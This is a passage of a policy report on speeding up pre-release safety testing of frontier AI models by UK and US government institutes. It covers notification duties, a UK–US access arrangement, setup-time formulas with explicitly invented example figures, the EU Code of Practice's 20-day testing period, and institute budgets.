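A more modest law would only require a developer to tell the institute that a powerful model is coming. The notice could give the planned release date, a rough description of what the model can do, and the name of someone who can approve a test. Thirty days' notice would match the longest period of access under the American order.

A developer could give notice of a new model and still refuse access, but the institute would know which model it couldn't test. With notice, it could have raised Mythos 5.1 with American officials in September, before the launch, and a minister could have started lobbying weeks earlier. Any refusal would also be on record, so Parliament could ask about it.

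Governments may find advance notice of releases easier to agree on than a right of access. Trump's AI task force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times, even though the president has repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety rules. Advance notice of a release is more commercially sensitive than a report of a past incident, so developers would want strict confidentiality. The institutes keep release dates secret under their existing agreements.

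Developers could also accept the duty by contract, without waiting for a law. A clause in the standing agreement could require them to tell the institute when another government has asked them to withhold a model, unless the law forbids disclosure. This would be especially useful to the UK institute, which may otherwise learn of such a request only from the press.

### An arrangement between the two governments

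Only an agreement with Washington deals with the problem that stopped British tests in 2026. The two institutes already had such an agreement, their 2024 memorandum, but it did not prevent the September hold.

One likely reason is that the Commerce Department's institute had signed the agreement for the United States, while the request came from the White House. A new arrangement would need to bind the Office of the National Cyber Director and probably the NSA. It should also set a time limit. For example, American agencies could have ten days alone with a covered model, after which the UK institute would get access unless a named official objected in writing.

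Joint testing would be faster still, since neither institute had to wait for the other in the joint tests of 2024. But the Americans want to secure government systems first, which makes joint testing harder because a British team would learn of weaknesses at the same time as the people trying to fix them. The two sides could begin with tests that don't involve American systems, such as biology or the model's behaviour as an agent, and leave the most sensitive hacking tests until after the ten days.

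American officials would have their own conditions. They could cite the UK institute's accident in July and ask for proof that its new controls work. British officials could hardly object, and might ask for the same in return.

| Remedy | Who has to agree | If the developer is reluctant | If the US government objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal right of access | Parliament | Strong, for models offered in Britain | Weak |
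| Duty to notify | Parliament, or developers by contract | Gives the institute time to ask | Gives ministers time to negotiate |
| UK–US arrangement | Both governments, including the White House | No direct effect | Strong, for as long as both sides honour it |

The last remedy depends on politics in both countries, and a later president could abandon it. It would still be worth having, since it could take effect long before any statute. A duty to notify would complement it, because a ten-day American review can start on time only if somebody knows the model is coming.

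### Preparing for a decision

Institutes can speed up the decision to allow a test while leaving the developer free to refuse. At present a test goes ahead only if several people approve it, and any of them can delay it by not replying. A standing agreement could instead give the institute each major model on a set date unless a named executive at the developer refuses in writing and gives a reason.

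The American order allows a similar head start, because a developer can ask for a designation while a model is still in training. The developer could tell the UK institute at the same time, and the two governments could discuss access while the lawyers and engineers do their work, instead of afterwards.

If permission to test a new model doesn't arrive, an institute can test an older version. The June directive left some users with Mythos Preview while Mythos 5 was unavailable. A team in that position could keep its connection working and run its new tests on the earlier model, then repeat them on the newer one once it had approval. The first round would teach the team something about the new model's likely weaknesses, but least about whatever the developer had most recently improved.

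## Calculating how much time permanent arrangements could save

A day saved on setup can give testers another day with the model or let the developer release it a day earlier. The outcome depends on what the developer does if the tests aren't finished by the launch date.

### Two formulas

Let S be the setup time, T the time the tests need, and W the testing window, all in working days. S and W must both start on the day the institute asks for the model. If a developer counts its window from first access, W is that window plus any notice it gave beforehand.

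If the launch date is fixed, setup uses up part of the window and the testers get the rest:

testing time = max(0, W − S)

The "max" stops the result from falling below zero, because testers can't have less than no time. If the developer has promised to wait for a minimum amount of testing, the launch moves instead:

delay = max(0, S + T − W)

The first formula seems to fit most of the tests on record. For example, OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 although the UK institute had been unable to check the final safeguards. In such cases, a slow setup does the developer little harm. Under the second formula, every lost day delays the developer's product, so its lawyers and engineers have a good reason to hurry.

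### An example with invented figures

Suppose, using invented figures, that an institute has a window of 30 working days and needs 20 of them for testing. It is cautious and spends nothing on vetting until it has a contract. Agreeing on legal terms takes 20 days. Once both sides have signed, site approval (10 days) and security clearance (25 days) start together, and connection takes another 4 days.

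S is 20 + 25 + 4, or 49 days. The ten days of site approval add nothing to S, because they end before the clearances arrive. If the launch date is fixed, the model is released 19 days before the testers can start. If the developer waits for the full test, the delay is 49 + 20 − 30, or 39 days, almost eight weeks.

| Already in place | Setup time | Delay, if the developer waits | Testing time, if it doesn't |
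|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49 | 39 | 0 |
| Approved site | 49 | 39 | 0 |
| Cleared staff | 34 | 24 | 0 |
| Standing terms | 29 | 19 | 1 |
| Standing terms and cleared staff | 14 | 4 | 16 |
| All three | 4 | 0 | 26 |
| All three, plus a 14-day wait for permission | 18 | 8 | 12 |

Standing terms cut setup by 20 days. A developer that waits for the tests can therefore launch 20 days earlier. If the launch date is fixed, the testers gain only one day, because setup was 19 days longer than the window. An approved site, added last, helps more when the launch date is fixed. The testers then gain ten days, while a developer that waits can launch only four days earlier, because only four days of delay remained.

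An institute facing fixed launch dates may therefore see almost no benefit from its first improvement and could wrongly conclude that the effort was wasted.

Approving the site in advance saves no time on its own, because staff clearance takes longer. Clearing only the staff in advance saves 15 days, compared with 25 for doing both, because site approval then becomes the slower step.

An institute can save some of this time without a permanent arrangement. If the lawyers, security staff and vetting officers all started on the first day, setup would take 29 days, the same as with standing terms. An institute that expects to sign should at least start vetting immediately.

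The example also treats the length of each step as known. Suppose each tester is equally likely to wait 15 or 35 days for a clearance, which still averages 25. A team of five would then wait just over 34 days on average for its last member to be cleared. A calculation based on averages will therefore underestimate both the delay and the value of clearing people in advance.

### The European minimum

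The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest to promising a minimum testing period. Its safety chapter, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, commits developers to give evaluators time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. It gives 20 business days as an example of a period that suits most risks and methods. A developer could justify a shorter period for a well-tried test, and an evaluator could ask for a longer one for a new method.

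The same standard applies to outside evaluators and the developer's own teams. But the 20 days include debugging, so a developer might count the connection work as part of that time. In the example, that would leave 16 days for everything else.

Two exemptions weaken the promise. A model does not need outside evaluation if it is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. To qualify, it must pose no materially different risks and score no higher on quick tests of ability, apart from negligible or harmless gains. A developer is excused if it searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any, though it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

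The Code's example of an early search is a public call open for 20 business days. That call and a 20-day test together take eight weeks, not counting contract negotiations. The second exemption could matter a good deal, since Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the pool of evaluators qualified to assess these models as very thin. A standing pool of testers would make it harder for a developer to say it had found nobody.

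The Code may also shorten negotiations elsewhere. It forbids developers from storing or analysing evaluators' questions and the model's answers without express permission, which is close to what the UK institute asks for. A developer that has already accepted this rule in the EU has little reason to spend weeks arguing about it with the institute.

The European Commission says that most relevant developers have signed the Code and that its powers to enforce the underlying law took effect on 2 August 2026. Developers must also tell the Commission once they know they are building one of the most advanced models. If the UK and US institutes received the same notice, they could make their requests months before launch, and W would be much longer. A month after the powers took effect, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Apollo Research had tested for three days. That doesn't prove a breach, because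 the 20 days are only an example and other evaluators may have had longer.

The European test barely fits into the 30 days that the US executive order allows. These are presumably calendar days, which include 20 to 22 working days. A 20-day test would leave at most two days for setup, so even the four-day connection in the example would delay the launch by two to four days.

### First tests, updates and classified work

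The example describes a developer and an institute that already know roughly what to expect from each other. The figures below, again mostly invented, show how the result changes in three other situations.

| Situation | Window | Testing needed | Delay with nothing in place | Delay with everything in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's first test | 30 | 20 | 63 | 0 |
| Routine update | 10 | 5 | 42 | 0 |
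| Model that needs classified tests | 30 | 20 | 170 | 0 |

An institute may already have a site and cleared staff from working with other companies, but it can't have a contract with a developer it has never dealt with. If agreeing terms takes 40 days and connection takes 8, setup for the developer's first test takes 48 days and the launch slips by 38. To avoid the delay, the two sides must sign a contract before there is a model to test, so institutes should approach new developers early, even if their first models are unimpressive.

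Tests of a routine update are short, and connection might take two days because little has changed. Without permanent arrangements, the institute would spend 47 days preparing for five days of tests. Few developers would accept that, so in practice nobody would test the update. Permanent arrangements probably make the largest difference for routine updates, because they allow tests that otherwise wouldn't happen.

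Classified tests change the critical path. The recent US figure for a Top Secret clearance is 148 days, or about 106 working days. If building and approving a secure site takes 150 working days, clearing the staff in advance saves no time by itself, the reverse of the original example. If the staff are already cleared, the site is already approved, and moving the model into the secure network takes ten days, the test fits the window exactly. Each day spent waiting for permission would then delay the launch by a day.

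Deeper access can cause a similar problem. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL3, the deepest of their access levels, for models with step changes in ability, or when the decision to release depends on the test results. In the second case, any delay in connecting the testers also delays the launch. If the special tools for AL3 took 15 days to set up, the original example would still have a five-day delay with all three permanent arrangements in place.

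### Using reported figures

Public evidence can replace some of the invented figures, though often the only figure available comes from another field. This table converts calendar days to working days where necessary.

| Quantity | Invented | Nearest reported figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal terms | 20 | 39, or 16 under a master agreement | Comes from clinical trials |
| Site approval | 10 | None | |
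| Clearance | 25 | 18 or 25 for the British SC target; 61 for US Secret | Many testers need no clearance |
| Connection | 4 | None | |
| Permission | 14 | 12 to 23 | One dispute, dated from news reports |
| Window | 30 | About 5 | Counted from access, without earlier notice |
| Testing | 20 | 20 in the EU Code; 5 to 10 for the UK institute's automated tests | Depends on the method |

The example optimistically assumes that a standing agreement eliminates negotiation. Hospitals with a master agreement still needed about 16 working days to settle terms for each trial. If a per-model schedule took that long, setup would take 20 days even with everything else ready, and the launch would slip by ten. The schedule therefore has to be short enough for two managers to sign within a day or two.

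With the American figure for a Secret clearance, clearing staff in advance saves 51 days by itself instead of 15, and becomes the most valuable step. But at least some of the US institute's testers seem to need no clearance. Without the 25-day wait for clearance, site approval is on the critical path, so approving the site in advance saves its full ten days. An institute should work out the critical path separately for its classified and unclassified tests before deciding where to spend money.

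The hold on British testing in autumn 2026 lasted between 12 and 23 working days, depending on when it began. Together with the four days of connection, it would have delayed a launch by 6 to 17 days or, if the launch date had not moved, left the testers with 3 to 14 days.

The time a developer allows for testing before launch matters most. If it gives one working week and no advance notice, a fully prepared institute that needs four days to connect has one day left for testing. To fit in the 20 days of testing in the European example, the developer would have to delay the launch by 19 days. Permanent arrangements can remove nearly all of the setup time, but they can't lengthen the testing window, so an institute should ask for earlier notice as firmly as it asks for standing terms.

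### What readiness costs

Permanent arrangements cost money even in months when there is no model to test. Suppose they require five staff: two spare testers with clearances, a security specialist, an engineer who maintains the connections, and a lawyer who also deals with the developers. At $250,000 each, the staff would cost $1.25 million a year, not counting any rent for a classified room or payment for idle computers.

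Congress gave the US institute up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), so readiness would take an eighth of its budget. A House committee has unanimously approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would have to provide the money separately. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. He acknowledged that nobody could yet say exactly how much the institute needed.

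The administration has asked for more than the bill would authorise. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, lists a request to raise the institute's funding from $11 million to $28 million in 2027, partly for tests of cyber, chemical and biological threats. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $844 million to $729 million. The institute's increase is not yet certain, because the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still working on a draft of the spending bill on 12 November, six weeks into the financial year. ABC News reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the institute more money.

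The UK institute can afford readiness much more easily. Research plans from DSIT, the British science department, allocate it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. The same five people would cost less than 2 per cent of its annual budget. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The article doesn't include the period, but if the money were spread over four years, it would raise the annual budget by half.

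Britain may already have saved some of this time. DSIT's 2025/26 annual report says the institute has "secured access agreements with the major frontier developers". These are probably the unpublished working terms under which it runs its tests. If they cover future models, the 20 days for agreeing legal terms should already have fallen close to zero, and spending more on lawyers would achieve little.

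The cost per model depends on how many models arrive each year. At 12 a year, $1.25 million comes to about $104,000 per model. If each test saves 45 days of setup, as in the example, each day saved costs about $2,300. At two models a year, each day saved costs almost $14,000.

Both results overstate the benefit of permanent arrangements. Even without them, an institute would keep its site between tests and wouldn't need to clear the same employees again for every model. If only the legal terms had to be negotiated from scratch each time, permanent arrangements would save 20 days per model, and at 12 models a year each day saved would cost about $5,200.

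The arrangements also differ in cost, because a standing agreement takes lawyers' time once, with occasional reviews, while spare testers draw a salary every month. The US institute should sign its agreements first and borrow cleared staff and secure rooms from other agencies where it can. It could then spend most of any new money on testers.

### More models than testers

Developers now release models often enough to keep permanent arrangements in regular use. DSIT says the UK institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, or roughly one a month.

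New models arrive faster than that. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic produced Mythos Preview, a newer version of it, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Mythos 5.1, and Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI produced GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna. If models that appeared together count once, that is at least nine occasions in 26 weeks, or about one every 14 working days.

In the example without any permanent arrangements, setup and testing take 69 working days. At this rate, four or five more sets of models would appear while the institute was still working on the first. With all three arrangements, setup and testing take 24 days, and only one or two more sets would appear in that time.

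Findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. A report published after two newer models have replaced the one it describes may still interest researchers, but it is too late to help the developer decide whether to launch that model.

However, faster setup doesn't shorten the tests, and launches tend to bunch together. Four of those nine launches fell between 3 and 22 September. If each had needed 20 working days of testing beforehand, four exercises would have been running at once in the last week of August, for only two developers. With six testers on each, an institute would have needed 24 people. The US institute would struggle to provide them, because its whole budget would pay for at most 40 staff.

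Once setup is short, the number of testers is likely to limit how much testing an institute can do. It could save its 20-day tests for models that are clearly more capable than their predecessors, and give the others a few days of automated checks. The EU Code's exemption for similarly safe models has a similar rationale. Short checks would still depend on permanent arrangements, because a month of negotiation would be hard to justify for a three-day test.
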